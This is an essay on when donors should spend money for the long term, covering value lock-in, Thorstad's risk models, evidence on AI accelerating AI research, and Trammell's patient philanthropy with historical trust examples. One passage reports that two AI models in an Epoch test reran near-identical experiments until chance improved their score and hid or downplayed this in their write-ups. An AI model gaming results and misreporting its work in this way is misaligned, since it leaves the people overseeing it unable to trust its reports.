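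The yearly chance of lock-in is unlikely to stay constant if lock-in depends on a new technology. Suppose instead that lock-in can't happen for ten years, has a one in three chance of happening in the following twenty, and can't happen after that. Donors who waited ten years would run no risk of acting too late, while those who waited thirty would run the same one in three risk as those who waited a hundred. Donors therefore need to know when the danger begins and ends as well as how large it is.

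The table also assumes that the good done now would survive a lock-in. If a donor pays to improve schools and a dictator later redesigns the population, the donor's work may be lost too. Let s be the share of the benefit that would survive, and P the chance that no lock-in happens before the successors act. Acting now then does P + s(1 − P) units of good for every unit it would do without a lock-in, so the successors need to do more than

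1 + s × (1 − P) ÷ P

times as much good. With a one in three chance of lock-in, P is 2/3. If the whole benefit would survive, the successors must do more than 1.5 times as much good. If half would survive, they must do more than 1.25 times as much, and if none would survive, they only have to do better at all. So a risk of lock-in is a reason to hurry only with work that would last through it, such as influencing which values or institutions a lock-in would preserve, or with work that makes lock-in less likely.

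### The danger of fixing our own values

People who fear that others will lock in bad values may want to lock in their own first. Suppose a coalition could do this today and thinks its values have a 60 per cent chance of being right. The future is worth 1 under the right values and 0 under the wrong ones. If the coalition waits a century, there is a one in three chance that rivals lock in their values first, and the coalition thinks those values have a 20 per cent chance of being right. Otherwise the coalition's successors choose, with an 80 per cent chance of being right.

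Locking in its own values now: 0.6

Leaving the choice open: (2/3 × 0.8) + (1/3 × 0.2) = 0.6

The coalition estimates that the two options are equally good, so it would act if it thought slightly less of its rivals. The rivals could reason the same way about the coalition, and each side might then rush to act first. The 60 per cent estimate also comes from the people whose values are in question. An educated European in 1600 might have been far more than 60 per cent confident that heretics should be punished.

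The coalition would do better to use its power to make lock-in less likely. If it cut the chance that rivals act first from one in three to one in six, leaving the choice open would be worth (5/6 × 0.8) + (1/6 × 0.2) = 0.7. This is a reason to act early even for people who expect their successors to have better values.

In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill says people may have to lock in a few institutions and ideas to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. He calls this the "lock-in paradox" and suggests, for example, international rules against any one country becoming too populous. Hanson objects that a central power strong enough to limit competition between nations could also lock in its own values, a danger he thinks MacAskill overlooks.

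## Is the arrival of advanced AI a short period of danger?

A high risk of catastrophe this century makes our own time decisive only if the risk is unusually high now, people can reduce it now, and it will be much lower afterwards. If the risk will be just as high in 2200, a donor's successors can work on it then with more money, and if nobody can reduce it, the money would do more good elsewhere.

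Ord estimated in 2020 that humanity faces a one in six risk of existential catastrophe this century. Some older estimates were higher. In a 2003 book, the astronomer Martin Rees gave civilisation a 50 per cent chance of collapsing by 2100. At a 2008 conference on catastrophic risks in Oxford, the median participant put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 19 per cent. These estimates are personal judgements that predate the present generation of AI, and they don't cover later centuries.

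Newer judgements about AI concern particular systems or particular ways AI could develop. METR, which evaluates AI models independently of their developers, considered the models that Anthropic, the company behind Claude, had in July 2026. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the catastrophic risk from them was low. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz is much gloomier about their successors. He thinks, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), that if AI starts to improve itself as soon as current trends suggest, it will probably kill everyone. Both could be right, since the systems he fears don't exist yet.

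### How constant danger shrinks the future

Longtermists often assume that the more dangerous the world is, the more good they do by making it safer. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, argues that this is usually wrong. He starts from a simple model by Ord and Thomas Adamczewski in which every century of human existence is worth the same and humanity has the same chance, r, of dying out in each one. The chance of surviving one century is 1 − r, the chance of surviving two is (1 − r)², and so on. The expected number of centuries still to come is therefore

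(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + … = (1 − r) ÷ r

If r is one in six, this is (5/6) ÷ (1/6), or 5 centuries, and the vast futures in longtermist calculations have almost disappeared.

Now suppose that donors cut this century's risk by a fraction f and leave later risks as they were. The chance of surviving this century rises by f × r. If humanity survives, it gets this century and can expect (1 − r) ÷ r more, which makes 1/r centuries altogether. The gain is

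f × r × (1 ÷ r) = f centuries

Halving the risk this century is therefore worth half a century, whether the risk falls from 20 to 10 per cent or from 2 to 1 per cent. A higher risk gives donors more danger to remove but a shorter future to save, and the two effects cancel out. Even removing all of this century's risk would be worth only one extra century. Thorstad adds that a project which cut the risk by a trillionth might do less good than lifting several people out of poverty.

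Pessimism about the risk weakens the case for reducing it even further if a given sum of money removes a fixed number of percentage points. Cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points is worth 0.005 centuries if the risk starts at 20 per cent, but 0.5 centuries if it starts at 0.2 per cent.

Thorstad tries several more generous assumptions. If each century were worth more than the last, so that the tenth from now was worth ten times as much as ours, cutting a 20 per cent risk by a tenth would be worth half as much as the present century. If the tenth were worth a hundred times as much, the same cut would be worth 4.5 present centuries. If donors could reduce the risk by a tenth in every century, they would gain only five-ninths of a century. Thorstad (2023) argues in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that longtermists often calculate with the cumulative risk over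 a very long future, when they should ask how an action changes the risk in each period.

### One dangerous century, then safety

The result is very different if the danger is temporary, as Sagan thought. Suppose that the risk is one in six this century and 0.01 per cent in every century after it. Humanity would then have a five in six chance of surviving this century, and if it did, it could expect 9,999 more:

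5/6 × (1 + 9,999) ≈ 8,300 centuries

Cutting this century's risk by a tenth would raise the chance of survival by one in 60, and so would be worth 10,000 ÷ 60, or about 167 centuries. The benefit depends heavily on how far the risk falls:

| Risk in each later century | Expected future | Value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| One in six, as now | 5 centuries | 0.1 centuries |
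| 1% | 83 centuries | 1.7 centuries |
| 0.1% | 833 centuries | 17 centuries |
| 0.01% | 8,333 centuries | 167 centuries |

The 0.01 per cent risk in the last row is Ord's estimate for natural dangers alone, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes. Total risk would fall that low only if nearly all the danger from human activity disappeared.

The length of the dangerous period matters too. If it lasts N centuries, and humanity can expect S centuries once it is over, then

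value of the cut = f × [1 − (1 − r)^N] + f × r × (1 − r)^(N − 1) × S

The first part is never more than f centuries, so a large benefit has to come from the second. That part shrinks quickly as N grows, because people who survive this century still have to survive the other dangerous ones. Thorstad assumes a risk of 20 per cent per century that later falls to 0.01 per cent. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 160 centuries if the danger lasts two centuries, 27 if it lasts ten and 0.1 if it lasts fifty.

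The same model applies to the choice between acting now and leaving the work to successors. If the danger ends with this century, successors who make the same proportional cut in the next one gain only about 0.08 centuries, allowing for the chance that nobody is left to make it. Acting now does 2,000 times as much good. But if the danger lasts for three centuries, it hardly matters in which of them the donor reduces the risk. At a risk of one in six per century, humanity has a 57.9 per cent chance of getting through all three. Cutting the risk by a tenth in any one of them raises this to 59.0 per cent. Money growing at 2 per cent a year would be seven times as large after a century, so the donor might do better to wait.

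Reducing this century's risk can be very valuable even if the danger probably won't pass. Suppose a donor thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the risk will fall to 0.01 per cent per century, and otherwise expects it to stay at one in six for ever. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth (0.1 × 167) + (0.9 × 0.1), or about 17 centuries. The figure would be close to the 0.1 of the constant-risk model only if Thorstad's doubts were strong enough to justify treating such a fall as extremely unlikely.

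### Why the danger might pass

Sagan was hopeful because people might grow wiser. He thought many of our dangers arose because we had become "powerful without becoming commensurately wise". Ord develops the idea by treating humanity as a single agent, still in its infancy, that could acquire virtues such as patience, prudence and unity. Thorstad replies that neither explains why this growth in wisdom should happen soon or how it would reduce the risk by so much. Going from one in six to 0.01 per cent means dividing the risk by more than 1,600.

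He tests the idea on two of the virtues. Several countries already contain at least 5 per cent of the world's people, so a single world government would look after at most 20 times as many people as each of their governments does now. More patient institutions would also help, but voters might reject a government much more patient than they are. The comparison with population is loose, because a government that cared 20 times as much about a danger might reduce it by a factor of far more or far less than 20. Thorstad's objection that the argument lacks a mechanism is harder to answer.

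Thorstad thinks the best argument for a time of perils is probably an economic model by Leopold Aschenbrenner. In the model, risk rises with consumption and falls with safety output. In the simplest case, risk is proportional to consumption divided by safety output, so if consumption grew by half while safety output doubled, risk would fall by a quarter. As people get richer, extra consumption adds less to their lives and they have more to lose in a catastrophe. A society that allocated its workers in the best way would therefore shift them towards producing safety, and risk could rise for a few centuries and then fall towards zero.

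Thorstad objects that AI and engineered pandemics are dangerous because of new technology, not consumption, and that safety work often needs new technology too. Learning to deflect asteroids would also teach people to aim them at Earth, which is why Ord himself is wary of such research. Countries also have little reason to allocate their workers in the best way, since each would like the others to pay for the world's safety. Even if Aschenbrenner is right, a rise in risk that lasts for centuries is too long to show that a donor should spend this decade.

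Settling other planets would mainly protect people from natural dangers, which on Ord's figures make up less than a thousandth of the total danger. A group able to release a pandemic that killed everyone on Earth could probably get it to Mars. Settlements around distant stars might have years of warning, though Thorstad expects building them to take many millennia.

In a footnote, he sets aside one reason because it raises too many questions for a single paper. Advanced AI could itself end the danger, for instance by putting civilisation under a single power able to manage every other risk. Such a power would closely resemble the institutions that could lock in bad values. AI might also reduce risk without such a power, by helping many countries to detect new diseases or check that others are keeping a treaty. But if many groups went on building more capable AI, each new generation could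 bring the danger back.

The large figures in the table require AI to remove most other dangers, as well as to stop being dangerous itself once the transition is over. Ord puts the risk from AI at about one in ten, which leaves about one in 15 from everything else. If the risk from AI disappeared after this century but the other risk continued, cutting this century's total risk by a tenth would be worth only a quarter of a century. AI could possibly remove most of the other dangers if it far exceeds human abilities, but that is a prediction about what people and AI systems will do with those abilities, and the speed of AI research can't confirm it.

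### How close the transition is

The speed of research can show whether the transition is likely to come within years or decades. The first sign of an intelligence explosion should be faster progress at the companies that use the most AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) looked for this sign. According to Lorica (2026) in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, a small team spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data, including test results for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees.

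METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Growth in the computing power used for training didn't explain the change. METR tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. It found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further over the next year.

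The figure of two is uncertain. METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analysed the test results, and including other companies' models reduced the estimate to 1.4. Many of the tests also consist of tasks with clear answers. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors, so outsiders can't check how much of the conclusion depends on that evidence.

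A doubling of progress implies a much larger change in how fast researchers work. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that AI improves through larger training runs as well as better methods. If only the methods are coming faster, researchers must be finding them two to three times as fast as before. They also need computing power for experiments. In her simple model, labour and experiments matter equally:

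pace of discovery ∝ √(research labour × computing power for experiments)

With the same computing power, finding methods twice as fast takes four times as much labour, and three times as fast takes nine times as much. Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra suggests that AI may now be multiplying labour by about ten. Anthropic's staff informally estimate a multiplier of about 12, which gives her estimate some support. But people may overestimate how much a tool helps them, and her estimate depends on giving labour and computing power equal weight. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

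According to Decrypt's October 2026 article *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, Google DeepMind, by contrast, said it had seen no significant speed-up in its work, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal measure of AI capability had risen steadily, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. But The News International reported in November that the company's AI chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, had called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains. The companies may be moving at different speeds, but they also measure progress differently, and only Anthropic's figures come from an outside investigation of this kind.

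OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how much research work AI agents can do alone. Given tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents completed an estimated 46 per cent in October, up from 23 per cent in March. Success varied greatly with the kind of work. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents completed 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75 per cent of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users.

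These percentages cover only the tasks that researchers chose to hand over, and a research project needs many tasks to go right. If a project had five independent tasks, each with a 46 per cent chance of success, an agent working alone would finish it about 2 per cent of the time. It would have finished about one project in 1,600 at March's rate, and would finish 31 per cent at a rate of 79 per cent per task. So agents that fail at most whole projects can still be only a few improvements away from doing them well.

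The research group Epoch AI tested two models on a whole research project, which was to invent a new way of improving an AI after its main training (Owen and Bye 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Each model could use 3,000 hours of AI chip time. Epoch compared the results with a recent human method that neither model had seen. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved at most 15 per cent of the human method's gain once the testers allowed for its slower training, and Anthropic's Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

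Both models also reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and their write-ups hid or downplayed this. Newer models that probably remembered the human method still couldn't fully reproduce its results. The test covers a single invention, and Owen and Bye note that recent models did far better than models from a year earlier would have. The result fits with METR's finding, because AI can make human researchers much faster long before it can replace them.

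It is harder to tell whether the acceleration will feed on itself. In September, Naam (2026) calculated in *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?* that the loop in which AI improves AI would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He argued that each advance needs far more resources than the last. He also saw no sign of runaway acceleration, but METR's assessment, published six weeks later, weakens that part of his case. The assessment doesn't show that progress will keep speeding up, since we would also expect a single doubling if AI gave research a large boost that then levelled off.

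### What forecasters make of it

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, changed its predictions within days of METR's assessment. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They mean, roughly, AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI that can automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

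In August, the group member who expected the fastest progress put the chance of the superhuman researcher arriving before 2029 at 50 per cent. His model gave a less than 4 per cent chance of the acceleration that the group now infers from METR's figures. Such a surprise is a reason to change the forecast but also to distrust the model, and Lifland and colleagues haven't worked out where it went wrong. METR's assessment was the biggest influence on their new dates, so those dates are not independent support for METR's conclusion.

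Past forecasts suggest that cautious predictions about AI can be wrong too. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, scored 18 months of predictions in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd predicted that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test, by the end of 2026, and it reached 94 per cent by September.

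For the near future, Todd's scores support MacAskill's decision to trust detailed arguments about AI over base rates, and they make superforecasters' disagreement with him less worrying. But mathematics test results and company revenue are much easier to predict and check than when AI will be able to run research without people. Forecasters who underestimated progress on those measures could still expect autonomous research too early.

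The evidence makes a transition to advanced AI within the next few years a serious possibility. A donor who planned to wait until 2060 would need a good reason to think the transition won't happen before then.

### Whether more money would change the outcome

The donor can't tell from dates alone what 10 million dollars would achieve. In Thorstad's model, the good done is the fall in risk that the money buys, multiplied by the length of the future that follows. If the donor pays for safety research that Anthropic or OpenAI would have done anyway, the fall in risk is zero, whether the transition comes in 2027 or 2047.

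A near transition can even reduce what the money buys. If AI is improving at twice its old pace, it will advance as much during a two-year study as it used to in four years, and the study's results may apply to systems that nobody uses any more. A student who starts a three-year doctorate in 2027 will finish after the dates that Lifland and colleagues think most likely. AI could speed up safety research as well, but in Epoch's test people had to check every result because the models' reports overstated their success. A false result about safety could do more harm than one about training methods.

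To estimate what more money would achieve, a donor needs evidence about what earlier work has changed. METR's investigation took a small team eleven weeks. It gave outsiders evidence about unreleased models that they couldn't have obtained themselves, and it moved some well-known forecasts by a year or more. On the day the results came out, METR also said that Anthropic's July models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI-driven progress. Five days later, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, citing its expectations for future models rather than METR's findings about current ones. The investigation changed what people believe, but it is too early to know whether it has made any company act more safely, or whether another $10 million would produce a second investigation as informative.

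## What does economic theory say about saving money for later?

A donor who doubts that 10 million dollars would change anything this year can invest it instead. At 5 per cent a year after inflation, it would grow to about 1.3 billion dollars in one century and 173 billion in two. MacAskill uses this 17,000-fold growth over two centuries in his case for saving. The economist Philip Trammell has worked out much of the theory of this "patient philanthropy", which he explained at length to Wiblin, Lempel and Harris in *Phil Trammell on how becoming a ‘patient philanthropist’* (2020).

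The result depends heavily on the rate of return. Over 200 years, money grows about 370-fold at 3 per cent a year and 750,000-fold at 7 per cent. American shares have returned roughly 7 per cent a year over the past century. Wiblin pointed out that such averages leave out stock markets that went to zero, as Russia's did. Trammell agreed and uses lower figures. *A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy* puts the real return on shares worldwide at about 5.2 per cent a year over the past 125 years.

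If the donor wants land or political influence, how much the fund can buy depends on its share of the world's wealth. That share grows only if the fund's return is higher than the growth rate of the world economy. A gap of one percentage point would multiply the share by about seven in 200 years, and a gap of two points would multiply it by about 52.

Trammell expects saving to stay attractive because most people are impatient. Suppose that, because people are getting richer, it will cost 4 per cent more next year to make someone better off by the same amount. People who didn't mind when a benefit came, or whether it went to them or their descendants, would accept a 4 per cent return on their savings. If they insist on 6 per cent, the other two points measure their impatience. A donor who cares equally about people at all times can then do about 2 per cent more good for each year of waiting.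 (Part of the return on shares also rewards people for taking risks, so impatience may explain less of it than the example suggests.)

By Trammell's figures, a hundred-year lease on land costs about 90 per cent as much as owning the land outright, so someone who buys land and sells such a lease on it pays only about a tenth of the purchase price to own it after the first century.

### How much to spend each year

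A fund that never spends anything does no good, so the donor also needs to know how fast to spend. Trammell's simplest answer adapts a model that the mathematician Frank Ramsey published in 1928. It uses three quantities:

- r is the yearly return after inflation.
- δ is the discount rate. Here it is the yearly chance that the money becomes useless for its purpose, because humanity dies out, somebody confiscates the fund, or its managers abandon its aims. It does not treat later people as less important.
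- η measures diminishing returns. If η is 1, doubling the amount spent in a year halves the good that one more dollar does. If η is 2, doubling it cuts that good to a quarter.

Under the best plan, the donor can't gain by moving a dollar from one year to the next. A dollar saved for a year becomes 1 + r dollars and has a 1 − δ chance of still being useful. So an extra dollar this year must do (1 + r) × (1 − δ) times as much good as an extra dollar next year, which is about 1 + r − δ when the rates are small. For the value of an extra dollar to fall that fast, spending has to grow each year by

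(r − δ) ÷ η

If the donor spends the same share, s, of the fund every year, the fund grows at r − s, and so does the spending. Setting the two growth rates equal gives

r − s = (r − δ) ÷ η

s = (δ + (η − 1) × r) ÷ η

*Estimating the philanthropic discount rate* gives the same formula in a slightly different form. When η is 1, the return drops out and the donor should spend a share δ of the fund each year. This is because two effects of a higher return cancel out when η is 1: each saved dollar grows more, but the fund is also larger later, so an extra dollar does less good.

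Trammell tentatively puts the yearly risk of confiscation or loss of purpose at 0.5 per cent. He based this figure on a quick look at institutions of the past thousand years that had clear aims and were meant to last. They typically kept to those aims for about 200 years. The figure leaves out the risk of extinction, so it is a low estimate of δ.

The formula can also allow for falling influence. If the same spending does h per cent less good with each year that passes, waiting costs as much as it would if the risk of losing the money were h points higher. The donor should then replace δ by δ + h. An h of 7 per cent means that influence halves about every ten years, as it might if the decisive events are close. For a fund of 10 million dollars with a 5 per cent return and a δ of 0.5 per cent, the formula gives:

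| | Influence stays level (h = 0) | Influence falls by 7% a year |
|---|---|---|
| η = 1 | Spend 0.5%, or $50,000 in the first year; the fund grows by 4.5% a year | Spend 7.5%, or $750,000; the fund shrinks by 2.5% a year |
| η = 2 | Spend 2.75%, or $275,000; the fund grows by 2.25% a year | Spend 6.25%, or $625,000; the fund shrinks by 1.25% a year |

Even when influence halves every decade, spending everything at once isn't optimal under the formula, because the good uses for money in a single year would run out. If returns diminish slowly, the formula can fail to produce a plan. With η at 0.5 and h at zero, the share to spend is minus 4 per cent, and the fund would never spend because every further delay increases the expected good.

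These shares apply to all the money that supports a cause, including what its donors will earn and give in future. One donor with 10 million dollars, in a field where others spend billions, hardly changes how much good the next dollar can do. If the others' spending stays level, that donor should save everything when r is greater than δ + h and spend everything when r is smaller. With the figures in the table, the donor should save everything if h is zero and spend everything if h is 7 per cent.

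In 2020 Trammell estimated that effective altruists, people who try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers, were spending about 5 per cent of their assets a year. With η at 1, that rate would be right if δ and h added up to 5 per cent. He thought they were spending somewhat too fast, but he told Wiblin and colleagues that there was perhaps a one in three chance he would later decide he should have recommended saving less.

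A high risk of extinction changes the formula's result less than we might expect. If cosmic rays that nobody could stop had a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone each year, δ would rise by one percentage point. With η at 1, the donor would then spend an extra 1 per cent of the fund each year. Extinction risk is a much stronger reason to spend soon when money can reduce it, because early spending does far more good in that case.

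### When some funders are more patient than others

The formula assumes that everyone who pays for a cause is equally patient. In *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, Trammell (2021) studies what happens when funders differ in patience and pay for public goods, such as defences against pandemics, which benefit people no matter who pays for them. In the simplest settings, the more patient funders spend nothing early and the less patient ones spend nothing late.

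To see why, suppose two funders support pandemic research over three decades. The impatient one has $80 million and cares half as much about each decade as about the one before. The patient one has $60 million and cares equally about all three. Savings earn nothing, and η is 1.

| Total spending, in millions of dollars | First decade | Second decade | Third decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the patient funder would like | 47 | 47 | 47 |
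| What the impatient funder would like | 80 | 40 | 20 |
| Both commit to a plan at the same time | 70 | 35 | 35 |
| The impatient funder spends first | 80 | 30 | 30 |

If both commit at the same time, the impatient funder pays for the whole first decade and 10 million of the second. The patient funder pays for the rest. The patient funder has no reason to add to the first decade, which already has twice as much money as either of the others. The impatient funder sees the third decade as overfunded and adds nothing to it.

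The impatient funder does better still by spending all 80 million in the first decade. The patient funder can then only divide 60 million between the remaining two decades. Total spending ends up closer to what the impatient funder wanted and further from what the patient one wanted. The patient funder can't gain the same advantage by threatening to leave the third decade without money, because that would mostly hurt the patient funder itself, which is the one that cares about that decade.

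A patient donor should look for work that impatient funders neglect. When COVID-19 spread in early 2020, Trammell thought patient donors should probably keep saving. Most of the damage would come within a few years, so governments and impatient donors were already willing to pay for whatever would help.

A patient donor can also pay others to be more patient, for example by promising to match what they spend in twenty years' time. Trammell (2020), in *Discounting for patient philanthropists*, finds that it is often best to invest everything until the fund is rich enough to do this. In a comment on *Phil Trammell: The case for ignoring the world's current problems*, he estimates that this would take about fifty years if there is one other funder, of equal size and ordinary impatience. For a donor who only wants people to be able to consume more, it might take a thousand years. With a 0.5 per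 cent yearly risk of failure, a fund would have less than a 1 per cent chance of lasting that long. Trammell accepts that the fund would probably fail first, but says that waiting would still do the most good on average.

All this assumes that the other funders spend early because they care less about later people. Many longtermists who spend quickly care just as much about later people but expect the danger to come soon. They disagree with the patient donor about h, and the donor should consider whether they are right before attributing their haste to impatience.

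### Giving people the money now

Bouchard (2025), in *Two arguments against patient philanthropy*, objects that the people a donor wants to help could invest the money themselves. Suppose a donor gives 10 billion dollars to the world's poorest people and they invest it at 7 per cent. After a century they have 8.68 trillion dollars. If the donor invests the money instead and hands it over in 2126, they receive the same amount but could not use any of it sooner. Most would spend the money on things like food, housing and medicine, which Bouchard thinks would probably help them more than investing it. He also doubts that they would thank a foundation for seizing half their income and investing it for twenty years.

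But the people who would receive the money today won't be alive in 2126. According to Trammell, people care less about their descendants than about themselves, so they save too little for them. A donor who gives the descendants equal weight may therefore do more good by waiting, even if people today would rather have the money. Whether the donor should overrule them is a moral question, and we can't settle it by comparing growth rates. The objection is also weak against saving for work on extinction risks, because a donor can't give money to people who don't exist yet.

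Bouchard's other argument is that saving lives will cost more as the world gets richer. At up to 5,500 dollars a life, 10 billion dollars saves at least 1.8 million people today. If the poorest countries are as rich in 2126 as the United States is now, saving a life there might cost 7.5 million dollars, and the fund's 8.68 trillion dollars would save only 1.2 million people. If the fund earned 5 per cent a year instead of 7, it would save only about 175,000. Waiting would save more lives than spending now if the cost of saving a life rose more slowly than the fund grew.

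For cash gifts, *A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy* compares the return on shares, 5.2 per cent a year, with the growth of poor people's incomes. The income below which the poorest tenth of the world's people fall has risen by 2.62 per cent a year over 35 years. If doubling someone's income halves the value of an extra dollar to them, a gift gains about 5.2 − 2.6 = 2.6 per cent in value for each year the donor waits. The charity evaluator GiveWell sometimes assumes that the value of an extra dollar falls faster, by about 1.59 per cent for each 1 per cent rise in the recipient's income (η = 1.59). The gain is then 5.2 − (1.59 × 2.62), or about 1 per cent a year, and a 1 per cent yearly risk of losing the money would cancel it.

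Trammell answers with an extreme case. He supposes that poverty disappears and that, in 279 years, the donor can only give to ordinary investors in rich countries, who are by then 250 times as rich as their counterparts today. At 4.4 per cent a year, each dollar saved has grown to 165,000 dollars. Even if an extra dollar is worth only 1/250 as much to these investors as to those today, the gift does 660 times as much good as giving one dollar to a similar investor now. By his calculation, that is slightly more good than the dollar would do for the world's poorest people today. He doesn't recommend such a gift and uses it only to show that saving could still do more good than giving now, even after all the better options had gone. The case assumes that more money keeps making people better off however rich they become, which nobody has been able to observe.

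For a donor worried about extinction, the problem is that governments or other donors may pay for the best projects first. If there were a two in three chance that this would leave the donor's fund with nothing useful to pay for, the fund's expected value would fall by two thirds. Trammell thinks this loss is small compared with the gain from the fund growing a thousandfold or more.

### Benjamin Franklin's two trusts

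The large figures depend on a fund surviving and keeping to its purpose for centuries. When Benjamin Franklin died in 1790, he left 1,000 pounds each to Boston and Philadelphia, a little under 9,000 dollars in total, in trusts that were to run for 200 years. The cities had to lend the money at interest to young married craftsmen who had finished their apprenticeships and were starting businesses. My Modern Met's *Benjamin Franklin 200 year gift* gives his forecast for Boston as 131,000 pounds after a century and more than 4 million after two. A 5 per cent annual return would produce those sums if the city spent about 100,000 pounds after the first century.

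Both trusts lasted the full 200 years, but they earned much less than Franklin expected. According to Time's *Ben's Bad Calculation*, borrowers who never repaid their loans drained the funds in the mid-nineteenth century. Apprenticeships also died out, so fewer people met Franklin's conditions. Philanthropy Roundtable's *What “Miracle of Compound Interest”?* reports that the Philadelphia fund held 172,350 dollars in 1907. Franklin had forecast the equivalent of about 580,000 dollars for the first century.

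Philadelphia then gave 133,076 dollars to the Franklin Institute, a science museum, and the remaining 39,000 or so grew to 2 million by 1990, or nearly 5 per cent a year before inflation. The fund eventually grew at about the rate Franklin had hoped for, but from a much smaller sum. Boston's fund reached 4.5 million. Yenawine (1995), in *Benjamin Franklin's legacy of virtue*, puts their combined value at 6.5 million dollars in 1991. Franklin had forecast 36 million, and the shortfall is larger after adjusting for inflation.

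The cities only partly followed Franklin's purpose. In Boston, the money helped to found a trade school, and more than 7,000 medical students received loans between 1960 and 1990, according to Mental Floss' *200 year old gift from Benjamin Franklin to Boston and Philadelphia*. Philadelphia first planned to spend its final share of 520,000 dollars on attracting tourists. After the public complained, a panel recommended using it to educate young people in trades and applied science. Most of the remaining money went to the two states.

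### Britain's National Fund

In 1928 a retired banker, Gaspard Farrer, anonymously gave almost 500,000 pounds to create the National Fund. The bank Barings was to invest it until it could pay off the whole British national debt, alone or together with other funds. Parliament first had to pass a special law, because English law restricted how long a trust could accumulate money, according to the judgment in a case about the fund's future, *Attorney General v Zedra Fiduciary Services (UK) Ltd* (Zacaroli, 2020). Farrer hoped that seeing the fund grow would persuade other rich people to add to it. Lord Dalziel left it more than 400,000 pounds in 1935, but few others followed, and nobody has given anything since 1982.

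The fund did well as an investment, reaching 512 million pounds by July 2020, nearly a thousand times its value in 1928. But the debt had grown from 7.6 billion pounds to 2,004 billion, so the fund had risen only from 0.007 to 0.026 per cent of the debt. At that pace it would have needed about another 600 years to catch up. Two economists who gave evidence to the court agreed that Farrer's plan had been reasonable in 1928, when governments were trying to pay off the debt. They thought its chances had become "vanishingly small" by 2020. Another world war had added to the debt, governments had stopped trying to pay it off, and investors expected lower returns.

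The trustees could release part of the money early if "national exigencies" required it, but they paid nothing towards the debt, even during the Second World War. The Attorney General, the government's chief legal adviser, eventually asked the court to release the fund. Some of the donors' relatives argued that the trust was invalid and the money should return to the families, while the trustee wanted it to go to other charities. In 2022 the judge ordered that the fund go to the Treasury, though he admitted that it would hardly dent the debt (Civil Society, *National Fund's £600m will not go to charity, judge decides*). The Court of Appeal agreed in November 2023 (Schofield Sweeney, *National debt reduced by £600 million in Court of Appeal ruling*, 2023).

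Paying out the money in 1928 would have cancelled an even smaller share of the debt, so waiting did make Farrer's gift achieve more, though Dalziel's bequest accounts for part of the rise. Farrer's mistake was to forbid the trustees to pay out until the fund reached a target that future governments could keep raising. A donor can avoid this by letting trustees decide when to spend, but that also gives them more freedom to abandon the donor's aims.

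### How much the failures count against saving

Funds that grow large may be more likely to lose their money. Trammell's example is the waqf, a charitable endowment under Islamic law that must serve its founder's purpose indefinitely. He recalls that waqfs came to own between 10 and 30 per cent of Egypt, Persia and the Ottoman Empire. Many carried out their purposes for a long time, but they eventually lost their property to confiscation or the First World War. He isn't sure that size was the cause, since many small fortunes disappeared too. Donors could spread their money over many separate funds, but a government could still tax all the funds or force them to spend. American foundations already have to pay out about 5 per cent of their assets a year. A fund that earned 5 per cent would never grow under that rule, though Trammell says charitable trusts can avoid it.

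We can't use Franklin's trusts and the National Fund to estimate how often long-lived funds fail, because people remember the few that lasted. But uncertainty about the failure rate strengthens the case for saving. Suppose the yearly risk is equally likely to be 0.1 or 2 per cent. A fund's chance of lasting 200 years is then either 82 or 2 per cent, which averages 42 per cent. A fund with the average yearly risk of 1.05 per cent would have only a 12 per cent chance. A donor who thinks that most funds fail can still expect a lot from saving if there is a fair chance that a well-designed fund would be much safer.

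Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving, launched a fund in 2021 based partly on Trammell's research. Founders Pledge's *Patient Philanthropy Fund* puts the fund's value at 3,249,320 dollars. The charity invests the money mainly for long-term growth, and a committee that includes Trammell can make large grants when it finds an exceptional opportunity, which might take centuries. Until then, the committee gives away less than 1 per cent a year, mainly to keep in practice. It granted 2,000 dollars in 2023, 2,600 in 2024 and 5,393 in 2025, the last of which went to METR for its work on measuring AI. The 2025 grant is about 0.17 per cent of the fund's stated value, a third of the rate recommended under the formula even when δ is 0.5 per cent, η is 1 and influence does not fall.

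Founders Pledge plans to make the fund an independent charity after ten years or when it reaches 100 million dollars. The fund would take about 70 years to reach that sum if it grew at 5 per cent a year and received no new gifts.

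## Should donors spend before AGI arrives, or while it arrives?

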